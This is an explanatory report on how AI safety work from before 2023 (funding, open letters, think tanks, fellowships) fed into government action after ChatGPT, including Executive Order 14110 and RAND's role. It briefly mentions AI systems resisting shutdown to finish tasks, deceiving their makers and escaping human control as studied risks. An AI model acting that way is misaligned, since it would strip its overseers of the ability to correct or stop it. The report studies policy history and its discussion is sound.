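# How AI safety work done before 2023 was used after ChatGPT

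## What had been built before ChatGPT and how attention rose

AI safety is a field of research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. It developed in the 2000s and 2010s, funded largely by charitable donations and well outside the mainstream. On 30 November 2022, the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Within a year, the US president had signed a long executive order on AI, the British government had hosted a summit on its dangers, and officials in both countries were looking for people who had already thought about the subject.

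"The surge" is the rise in public and government attention from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2024. "The groundwork" is the concepts, methods, datasets, organisations, relationships and trained people that existed before then. The question is how much of the groundwork governments and companies actually used, and how much of what they did only appears to draw on it.

### A small field with a large worry

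The field's main worry is AI systems more capable than people. In August 2022, the careers charity 80,000 Hours published Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a long introduction to the subject. Hilton thought machines might outperform humans at many or all tasks within a few decades. Disaster could then come by accident, if developers failed to make such systems do what they intended (the alignment problem), or on purpose, for instance if AI made conflict between states worse. The worst cases are existential, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human power. Hilton put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe within a hundred years at around 10%, but conceded that some experts said 0.5% and others well over 50%, a range that suggests nobody knew how to measure the risk.

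In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace these ideas to two small institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. It changed course in 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligence might wipe people out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience. Critics complained that few people at either institute had a background in technical AI research, so their concepts might not fit real systems.

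A separate community, AI ethics, was working on bias, discrimination, transparency and corporate power. Before 2022 it had more success with governments than the AI safety community did. Campos and Schiff note that official AI strategies in that period very commonly had long sections on ethics.

In December 2022, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* gave a figure of around 400 people worldwide working on the extreme risks from AI, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. That part of the estimate, which took about two days in all, is the geometric mean of three counts, or about 310. Two counts relied on lists of organisations and gave averages of 196 and 267 full-time technical researchers. The third also included some academic computer scientists and gave 580. The same calculation for strategy and governance gives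 a little over 100 people. The size of the field therefore depends a good deal on whether it includes professors who study, say, the reliability of image classifiers. But even 1,000 people would have been very few compared with the AI industry. Spending was similarly lopsided, as Hilton estimated that about $50 million went on reducing the worst risks in 2020, compared with billions on making AI more capable.

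### What those people produced

Much of the technical research was about understanding models. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted safety papers by subject and found that 56% of those from 2020 dealt with interpretability and understanding, which includes work on what goes on inside a model. Another 18% belonged to agent foundations, the field's most theoretical branch. Much of this work would have been of no use to a government worried about people misusing chatbots. Papers on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while agent foundations fell below 1%. Some years in the series have fewer than fifty papers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

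ChatGPT, which set off the surge in attention, was partly a result of safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. OpenAI used this method to train ChatGPT.

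Policy researchers had also studied their own chances of influencing governments. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, treated AI researchers and campaigners as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and a common policy aim. Such networks tend to persuade governments when the issue is prominent and uncertain, and when they have access to decision-makers, get involved early and are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought the AI community met these conditions. The evidence included a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which led to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI with over 8,000 signatures. Belfield forecast that the window of influence might shrink over the next few years as the subject lost its novelty and became more political. Instead, ChatGPT opened a policy window, a short period in which governments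 are unusually willing to act. Belfield had allowed that technical breakthroughs might keep creating new policy problems.

Tests also existed, though mostly for a different kind of AI. OpenAI's Safety Gym, from 2019, was a set of simulated environments in which a learning agent had to reach goals without running into hazards. It could not test whether a chatbot would help someone make a weapon. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's public language, found that the company's technical use of the word "safety" at the time centered on Safety Gym.

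The best-known example of data collected before ChatGPT is a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked machine-learning researchers when they expected AI to exceed human performance. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended $345,000 for an expert survey by the group. Fellowships helped train researchers. In April 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.84 million over five years for eleven PhD students who wanted to make the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research.

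### Where the money came from

Much of the funding came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how the movement's organisations rank causes by importance (how big the problem is), tractability (how much can be done about it) and neglectedness (how little others already spend on it). AI risk ranks high if one accepts that it could cause extinction and that only a few hundred people work on it. Many of the movement's organisations shifted from global poverty to AI risk in recent years. Some critics thought the shift rested on unwarranted speculation about the future, and others objected that the movement prefers individual donations to political change.

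Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of AI safety work. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so documents from the surge use the older name. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts its giving to AI safety between 2017 and 2024 at about $336 million, some 12% of all its giving. It is still an important funder. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had investigated misbehaving OpenAI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

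Funding for AI safety was much less secure in November 2022 than it had been that summer. The Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, nineteen days before ChatGPT came out, and some recipients had to return their grants. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value over the year. Open Philanthropy also opened a programme for grantees affected by the Future Fund's collapse.

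### From ChatGPT to the EU AI Act

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. |
| 24 April 2023 | The UK government announces £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the forerunner of its AI Safety Institute (AISI). |
| 16 May 2023 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies before a US Senate subcommittee. In July the same subcommittee hears Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. |
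| 30 May 2023 | AI scientists and company leaders sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110. |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. |
| 13 March 2024 | The European Parliament approves the EU AI Act. EU member states give final approval on 21 May, and the act enters into force on 1 August. |
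| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the UK host a second summit, in Seoul. |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. |

The field grew as attention rose. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Technical staff doubled to 600, while non-technical staff, mostly in policy and advocacy, grew from 100 to 500. Some of that increase probably comes from a broader definition of the field, since the 2025 list includes AI ethics groups such as the AI Now Institute. Some also comes from government hiring, as AISI accounts for 75 of the 1,100 workers and the European AI Office for 50, and neither body existed in 2022.

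The Bletchley summit came closer to the field's own agenda than any other event in the table. The British government limited it to the safety of the most advanced general-purpose models and invited countries that earlier AI forums had left out, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the four risks discussed: misuse, mainly by non-state groups; unexpected capabilities; "rogue AI" that escapes human control; and the effects of AI as it spreads through society. Delegates concluded that current systems were fairly easy to control and posed no existential risk, but ministers were now discussing a scenario that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's circle had once debated on mailing lists. Many people disliked the choice of subject. Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London on the first day, asked whether losing health cover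 because of a faulty algorithm wasn't existential for the patient. Most of the civil society groups in London were not invited and met at the British Library instead.

Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the summit opened. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies. It set out eight principles, which covered workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy as well as safety, and then assigned tasks with deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to produce guidelines for safe development and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) and to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Companies had to report their largest training runs to the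 government, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### Telling use from resemblance

Parts of the order match the field's earlier papers, but the matches vary widely in strength as evidence that the earlier work was used. They fall into three grades. Direct use means that an official text names the earlier work, or that a government or company hired or contracted the people who did it. Probable use means that a policy matches earlier work and someone has documented a route from that work to the policy. Resemblance means that a policy matches earlier work but no one has documented a route.

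One of the tasks the order gave NIST was to write a companion for generative AI to the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST had released in drafts in 2022 and published in January 2023. This is direct use, because the order cites the framework by name and number. If the order had asked for a guide with the same structure but never mentioned the framework, it would be probable use if meeting records showed that the NIST staff who wrote the framework had briefed the White House drafters. Without such records, it would be a resemblance, however close the wording.

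The order's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The clause resembles Bostrom's 2014 description of AI systems that deceive their makers. Open Philanthropy has also said that its grantees contributed to the order, but this is a funder's account of its own success, and it doesn't connect any particular grantee with any particular line. Classifying the clause as a probable use of earlier safety work, rather than a resemblance, would require evidence such as a draft, a memo or a named adviser.

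A policy can match an earlier paper without having been influenced by it. Two groups studying the same technology will often have the same idea independently, or they may have borrowed it from the same source. Red-teaming, for example, was a military and cybersecurity practice long before AI researchers took it up. Real influence can also be missed, because an adviser can change a minister's mind in a conversation that leaves no record. Showing that a paper influenced a policy therefore requires evidence of how the idea reached policymakers, not just a resemblance.

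## Academic networks and the 2023 statements on extinction risk

The idea that AI might cause human extinction is unusually easy to trace into government, because its supporters stated it in signed public letters. In 2015 a researcher who raised the subject could expect ridicule from colleagues. By the autumn of 2023 the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission had both quoted a warning about it in major speeches. Many of the people behind this change had known one another for years.

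### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, organised the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and the resulting open letter. The letter was mild and only four paragraphs long. The twelve-page list of research priorities that went with it included a problem that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's circle had worried about for years. A system trying to complete a task has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't complete the task once it is off. The letter's signers included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. All three signed the extinction statement eight years later.

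David Krueger, then a master's student of Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal, thought the list lacked urgency. In an email from the time, which he reproduces in *Diary of a Doomer*, he guessed that the authors had deliberately held back "to gain wider support". By Krueger's account, Bengio blamed the worry on people reading too much science fiction, played it down on Radio Canada, and sent his laboratory's mailing list an article critical of the letter. The argument that followed ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Bengio changed his mind years later, and he has described a book by Russell as a turning point, as Brownell (2023) reported in *Doom, Inc*.

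The institute held a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California, which produced the Asilomar AI Principles. According to Belfield, several thousand AI researchers signed them, and other groups then published more than a dozen sets of principles. This order of events doesn't show that the Asilomar principles influenced the later sets, so this report counts any link as a resemblance.

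Researchers had also tried letters with sharper demands. In April 2018, fifty of them announced a boycott of the Korean university KAIST over its work with an arms company, and KAIST soon promised not to develop autonomous weapons. That same month, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project, and by June Google had said it would not renew the contract. A 2015 letter against autonomous weapons had more signatures, about 4,500, but no international ban followed. Belfield attributes the successes partly to bargaining power, since AI specialists were scarce and their employers could not easily do without them. The KAIST and Google signers could withhold something the recipient needed, which mattered more than their number.

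### Hendrycks prepares for a flood

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, co-founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022. He later wrote that he had expected "a huge flood of interest" and had spent much of that year preparing for it. He had helped create MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers dozens of academic subjects, and he thought models would score high enough on it in 2023 for Google to see AI as a threat to its search business. He also expected this interest because, at a party some time before ChatGPT, he had noticed that well-connected guests were becoming much more anxious about AI.

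Hendrycks cut back his technical research and worked on outreach and introductory documents, some for experts and some for the public. He held one finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4, the more powerful model that OpenAI released in March 2023. He thought another paper had come out about a year too early.

Hendrycks wrote this account in 2023, after the surge in interest had begun, and a conversation at a party is weak evidence that he predicted it. He may be remembering only the hunches that came true. But the Center existed before the surge, and he had already spent time explaining the risks to outsiders when most of his colleagues were still writing for one another. He didn't claim to have foreseen everything, and he conceded that the Center's newsletter began only in 2023.

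### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published its next major letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4. The signers called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The opening paragraph quoted the Asilomar principles, which were the institute's own earlier work.

More than 1,000 people had signed by the end of the month, and the total eventually passed 30,000. The signatories included Russell, Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio also tried to recruit others, including Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who told Brownell that he "wasn't interested at all". Sutton had read Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark and found none of their arguments plausible.

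The moratorium that the letter called for had still not happened at the end of May, as Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* noted, and it never did. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) observed that few people at the leading laboratories had signed. The signers were in a weaker position than the Google employees of 2018 because most of them did not train large models and so could not refuse to.

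### Twenty-two words

In April 2023, Krueger (2023) asked in *Facing AI extinction* why more experts weren't speaking up. He had in mind a recent White House briefing where the press secretary had laughed at a question about whether AI might kill everyone. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" the statement on extinction risk that followed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, the Center wrote it. Both accounts could be true if Krueger proposed the statement and the Center's staff drafted and organized it.

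The statement, released on 30 May, is a single sentence of 22 words. The signers declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hendrycks told Roose that he hadn't wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list dilutes the message and gives people more to disagree with. Keeping the statement short also made it vague. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the signers didn't specify what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do it.

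The Center for AI Safety aimed its *Statement on AI Risk* at experts who already worried about extinction but kept quiet. In the introduction, the organisers wrote that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many such experts there were, meaning that each would know about the others and know that the others knew too. A researcher who feared looking foolish had much less to fear once Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, had signed. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had raised such concerns only in private.

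The organisers approached people in an order that fits this purpose. They first showed the text to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. They then took it to several big AI companies, where some employees signed. ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* credits the Center with persuading major industry figures to go public.

The Future of Life Institute also invited its contacts to sign. In late May, Tegmark emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico who had signed the pause letter, under the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Brena declined. He had signed the March letter because he was worried about jobs and about companies taking people's data. He thought the new statement's comparison with pandemics was manipulative so soon after COVID-19.

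More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, and TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* later put the figure at over 500. The pause letter had far more signatures but had mostly failed to attract these people. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the new statement. Sam Altman had criticised the pause letter, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) listed him and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, among the new names. Musk and Wozniak, who had signed the pause letter, did not sign this one. Nor did anyone in Meta's leadership, including Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. Bengio and Russell signed both.

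Not every signer thought extinction was a real possibility. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) explained that he had signed although he did not think AI could wipe people out. He thought he was ranking the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as something "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and the headlines surprised him. The list of signers is therefore poor evidence of what experts believed about extinction, and surveys are better suited to that question.

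The organisers were better at recruiting signatories through their contacts than at processing signatures. In a comment on *Statement on AI Extinction*, an online announcement of the release, one supporter complained that no new names had appeared on the list since at least the day before the launch, and that people who had signed at the urging of colleagues couldn't find their names. The supporter added that this was the second such effort with the same problem, and offered to find volunteers for the next one.

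### What governments did with it

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament. Sunak also quoted it in a speech on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit.

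The Center for AI Safety also counted a new US research plan, which called for more work on existential risk from highly capable AI, as a sign that officials were listening. But the White House published the plan on 23 May, a week before the statement came out, so the statement can't have caused it, though the same general alarm may have.

Leaders who quoted the May 2023 statement in speeches were using it directly, but the statement isn't part of the work done before 2023. That earlier work was building the relationships behind the statement, and their influence on the speeches counts as probable use. Emails, testimony and news reports document how the network produced the signatures, and the speeches show that the statement reached heads of government. Nobody has documented a particular policy that Sunak or von der Leyen adopted because of it. The statement also remained in use for a long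 time in smaller settings. One signer, commenting under its online announcement, described showing a slide with the sentence and selected names in almost every talk to officials and business leaders.

Krueger himself is an example of direct use, since the British government took him on. He spent six months helping to set up AISI and left in early 2024, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. He has since called many of the methods "silly" and now campaigns for international limits on what AI systems can do.

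According to *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*, Bengio was commissioned in November 2023 to lead a "State of the Science" report on the most capable AI models. The project was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. An interim version appeared in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition was published as the International AI Safety Report in January 2025. A second edition, with more than 100 contributing experts, came out in February 2026. In it, Bengio and the other contributors sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. They treat loss of human control as a type of malfunction and note that experts disagree about how likely it is.

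The government's choice of Bengio was probably a use of earlier AI safety work. He belonged to the network, but his fame came from deep learning, and a government looking for an eminent computer scientist might have picked him anyway. The safety field had contributed to his conviction that the subject mattered, through Russell's book and perhaps through years of argument with a stubborn student. The report has outlasted the public mood that helped produce it. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had started using AI for work and children's birthday parties and had stopped discussing the end of the world.

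### The quarrel with AI ethics

Many AI ethics researchers thought both letters did harm. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors responded within days to the pause letter, which had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They objected to being cited alongside its other sources. They also argued that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected how companies were already exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that monitors automated decision-making, objected that talk of extinction served the companies and drew attention away from present harms. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing problems.

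The complaint about companies has some merit. Saying that AI is powerful enough to end the world also implies that it is an impressive product and that its makers are the obvious people to consult about it. Altman supported a licence requirement for the largest models, which an established company can afford more easily than a new one. Amir Hajian, a data scientist at a Toronto company, told Brownell that the success of the message might help firms that already had a lead. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) advised readers to look for the ideology behind each camp's choice of words, since one group spoke of "safety", another of "ethics" and others of security or economics. Some of Hinton's former colleagues were also angry that he had not spoken up earlier, when Google's AI ethics researchers lost their jobs.

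Commercial motives can't explain most of the signatures, however, because most of the signers were academics with no model to sell. They also don't explain why Krueger had been making the same argument since he was a student. Critics said that signing a sentence about extinction was much easier for professors than changing their own research. That may be true of some of them, but it has no bearing on whether the sentence is correct. Brownell reported that both organisations behind the letters had received money from Open Philanthropy, but that has no bearing on it either.

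Hendrycks did not dismiss the harms AI was already causing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address them. A week later the Center backed proposals from the AI Now Institute, an AI ethics group, to make developers legally liable for harm and to let people override a system's decisions. It argued that such rules would help with both biased software and dangerous autonomous systems. Bengio also considers the choice between ethics and safety a false one, according to the outline of *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio*.

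Some evidence suggests that concern about extinction risk did not displace concern about AI's current harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which remained the greater concern. Earlier, in late 2023, Erich Grunewald had examined search interest, funding and policy and found little sign that attention to current harms had fallen. Executive Order 14110 is consistent with these findings, since it covered both kinds of concern.

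This evidence is good on public opinion but weaker on access to power. Survey participants give up nothing by reading a headline, but the Bletchley summit had a fixed number of seats and a two-day agenda, and most civil society groups got no seat. Displacement did happen, then, at the event where the extinction statement had the most influence.

Stix and Maas (2021) warned in *Bridging the Gap* that AI policy had a "closing window of opportunity". If people worried about present harms and people worried about long-term ones quarrelled in public, officials might come to treat them as rival interest groups instead of a body of experts, and both could lose influence "right as their voices are needed most". As a cautionary example they cited nanotechnology, where a bitter debate in 2003 between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature. They contrasted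 that debate with the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on standards for work with recombinant DNA, and with the scientific consensus that helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

Stix and Maas proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for a deal between people who support the same measure for different reasons. The May statement was a little like this, since Schneier and Krueger could both sign it although only one of them thought extinction was a real prospect. But it contained no measure for signatories to support, and it did not end the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers.

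The warning proved only partly true. The division did not stop the safety camp from gaining influence in 2023, when company heads and prime ministers listened to it, and mainly hurt the ethics groups left out of the Bletchley summit. Stix and Maas had also expected political moods to shift and make progress harder. In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its instructions on both civil rights and dangerous models.

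## Researchers, think tanks and funders close to government

The extinction statement reached heads of government largely because its signers were famous, but access also came through people officials already knew. By November 2022, several researchers who worried about advanced AI had worked in the White House or run a government research agency. Open Philanthropy had also put about $100 million into a Washington think tank and a program to place technology experts in government.

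### From Georgetown to the White House

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank that opened at Georgetown University in 2019 to study technology and national security. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the agency that funds advanced research for the US intelligence services. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch and another $42 million in 2021, which was nearly all of its funding. A CSET spokesperson said the centre had complete discretion over its research and that some of its staff emphasised the harms AI was already causing.

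Matheny worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, in senior posts on technology and national security. He recruited Benjamin Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help write the administration's AI policy. Buchanan joined under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. The documents behind the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's work in the White House, although Open Philanthropy had funded CSET. Buchanan told the newspaper that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

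This is direct use, since the government hired people who had done the earlier work. The hiring began before the surge. Buchanan is best known for helping to design the limits on advanced chip exports to China, the first of which came in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT.

CSET probably deserves less credit for Matheny's own access to government. He had already run a federal research agency, so he was a plausible candidate for a White House job even without CSET. CSET added a staff of specialists, and Matheny knew which of them to consult.

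### Fellows on Capitol Hill

Congress had very few staff who understood AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, offered to lend it some as fellows and pay their salaries. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group, so the program existed before Congress began asking about chatbots.

By October 2023, Politico had counted more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

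It is much less clear what the fellows changed. At least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. But a spokesperson for Senator Todd Young said that the fellow in his office had "limited involvement in AI policymaking", and the one at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked mostly on a law about chips and science funding. That committee later hired its fellow full-time. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, which never became law. Congress used the programme directly, but public evidence doesn't connect any fellow with a particular provision.

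Critics also suspected that the programme favoured applicants with a particular point of view. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But in August 2022 Open Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The denials could still be true, because a funder can attract sympathetic applicants by describing its interests, without testing anyone's beliefs. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said he hoped government offices would one day have enough experts of their own to make such fellowships unnecessary.

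### What RAND did

RAND, a nonprofit that has done research for the US government since the 1940s, is far older and larger than either organisation. ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* reports that it has nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue. Matheny became RAND's chief executive in 2022, after leaving the White House. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with him there, moved to RAND the same year.

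In an April 2023 email, Alstott circulated a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet and told them he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. RAND's spokesperson confirmed the email to Politico and said the document wasn't final. On 19 September Alstott testified before a Senate subcommittee. Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) also lists CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, as a witness. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October.

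It is undisputed that RAND helped with the order, but accounts differ on how much. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out these accounts in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Days before the signing, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped the White House draft the order. In December 2023, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, which covers safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025, RAND told Fox News that Matheny personally had "no role" in crafting the order, though its researchers had provided expertise on request.

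These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "initial recommendations" can run to many pages and Matheny could lead an organisation that helped without writing anything himself. But the accounts don't show how much of RAND's text survived.

### Alstott's six recommendations and section 4

Cruz claimed that the order captured all six recommendations in Alstott's Senate testimony. The claim is easy to check because both texts are public. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) lists the recommendations on a single page, and the order is in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

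| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of very large computing clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips) must report them, secure them and check the identity of customers running very large computations. | Owners must report large clusters, with their location and total computing power. The Commerce Department must propose rules on reporting foreign customers' large training runs and on identity checks by foreign resellers. | Partial. No security duty for clusters, and no checks on domestic customers. |
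| 2. Developers of the most powerful models must keep them secure against theft and leaks, with a possible threshold of 10^26 operations. | Developers must tell the government how they protect training and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The interim threshold is 10^26 operations. | Partial. Same threshold, but a duty to report security measures, not to have them. |
| 3. Independent assessors must examine these models before, during and after training. Unsafe models could be held back. | Developers must report the results of red-team tests. NIST must write guidelines for testing, and the Energy Department must build testing tools. | Weak. No independent assessment and no power to stop a release. |
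| 4. Companies and agencies should have a legal safe harbour for sharing safety and security problems. | Nothing equivalent. | None. |
| 5. Providers of gene synthesis, and of the machines that do it, must check who their customers are. | The White House science office must write a screening framework, including customer screening. Agencies that fund life-science research must make its use a condition of funding. | Partial. Binding only through research funding. |
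| 6. Providers must screen synthetic genetic material above a length such as 50 base pairs, using a shared and regularly updated system. | The framework must include ways to identify dangerous sequences. NIST must start work on technical standards, and Homeland Security must plan stress tests. | Partial. No minimum length and no general duty to screen. |

Cruz was wrong about the six proposals. Five have some counterpart in section 4, but the order adopted none in full. The counterpart to the third is the furthest from what Alstott wanted. He compared that proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, in which the regulator can refuse permission. Under the order, a company could report alarming test results and still release the model.

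The two texts also set different thresholds for clusters. The order applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take between 25,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chips of 2023, depending on how the chips store numbers. Alstott's example would have covered much smaller clusters.

As the table shows, Alstott generally asked for duties, while the order mostly created reports, guidelines and conditions on federal money. The law probably explains much of this difference. A president can't set up a licensing system by decree, and Biden had to rely on existing statutes, such as the Defense Production Act for the companies' reports and an emergency-powers law for the rules on cloud computing. RAND's drafts may have been as cautious as the order, for the same reason. The testimony was addressed to Congress, which could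 have gone further.

### How much the match proves

Some of the closer matches had other possible sources. The requirement to report on the security of model weights resembles a promise that AI companies had already made to the White House. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND report on protecting weights, pointed this out in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, and said that neither he nor his research centre at RAND had been directly involved in the order or aware of it. His denial doesn't cover Alstott, who co-wrote the report. On gene synthesis, the order directs officials to build on existing government guidance.

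Large parts of section 4, including the provisions on labelling AI-generated content and on critical infrastructure, have no counterpart in the testimony. The timing is also a problem, because the White House may already have had RAND's drafts by 19 September, in which case the testimony was a public version of advice already given. One would expect a close match whether or not it had them.

The better evidence is that White House officials got help drafting the order from RAND, which was led by their former colleague. RAND has confirmed this. Its recommendations date from 2023, so they aren't part of the earlier groundwork. That groundwork was its people, who knew the subject and how the White House worked. The order is a probable use of it rather than a direct one, because the White House consulted the researchers but didn't hire them, and the order doesn't name RAND. Without the drafts,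 outsiders can't tell which sentences RAND supplied.

### Money before and after ChatGPT

Open Philanthropy's role is easy to misjudge if its grants are added together, because they fall into two periods.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead of 2019 launch | CSET | $55 million | Founding support |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Further support |
| 2022 | Horizon fellowships | nearly $3 million | First group of fellows |
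| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund |
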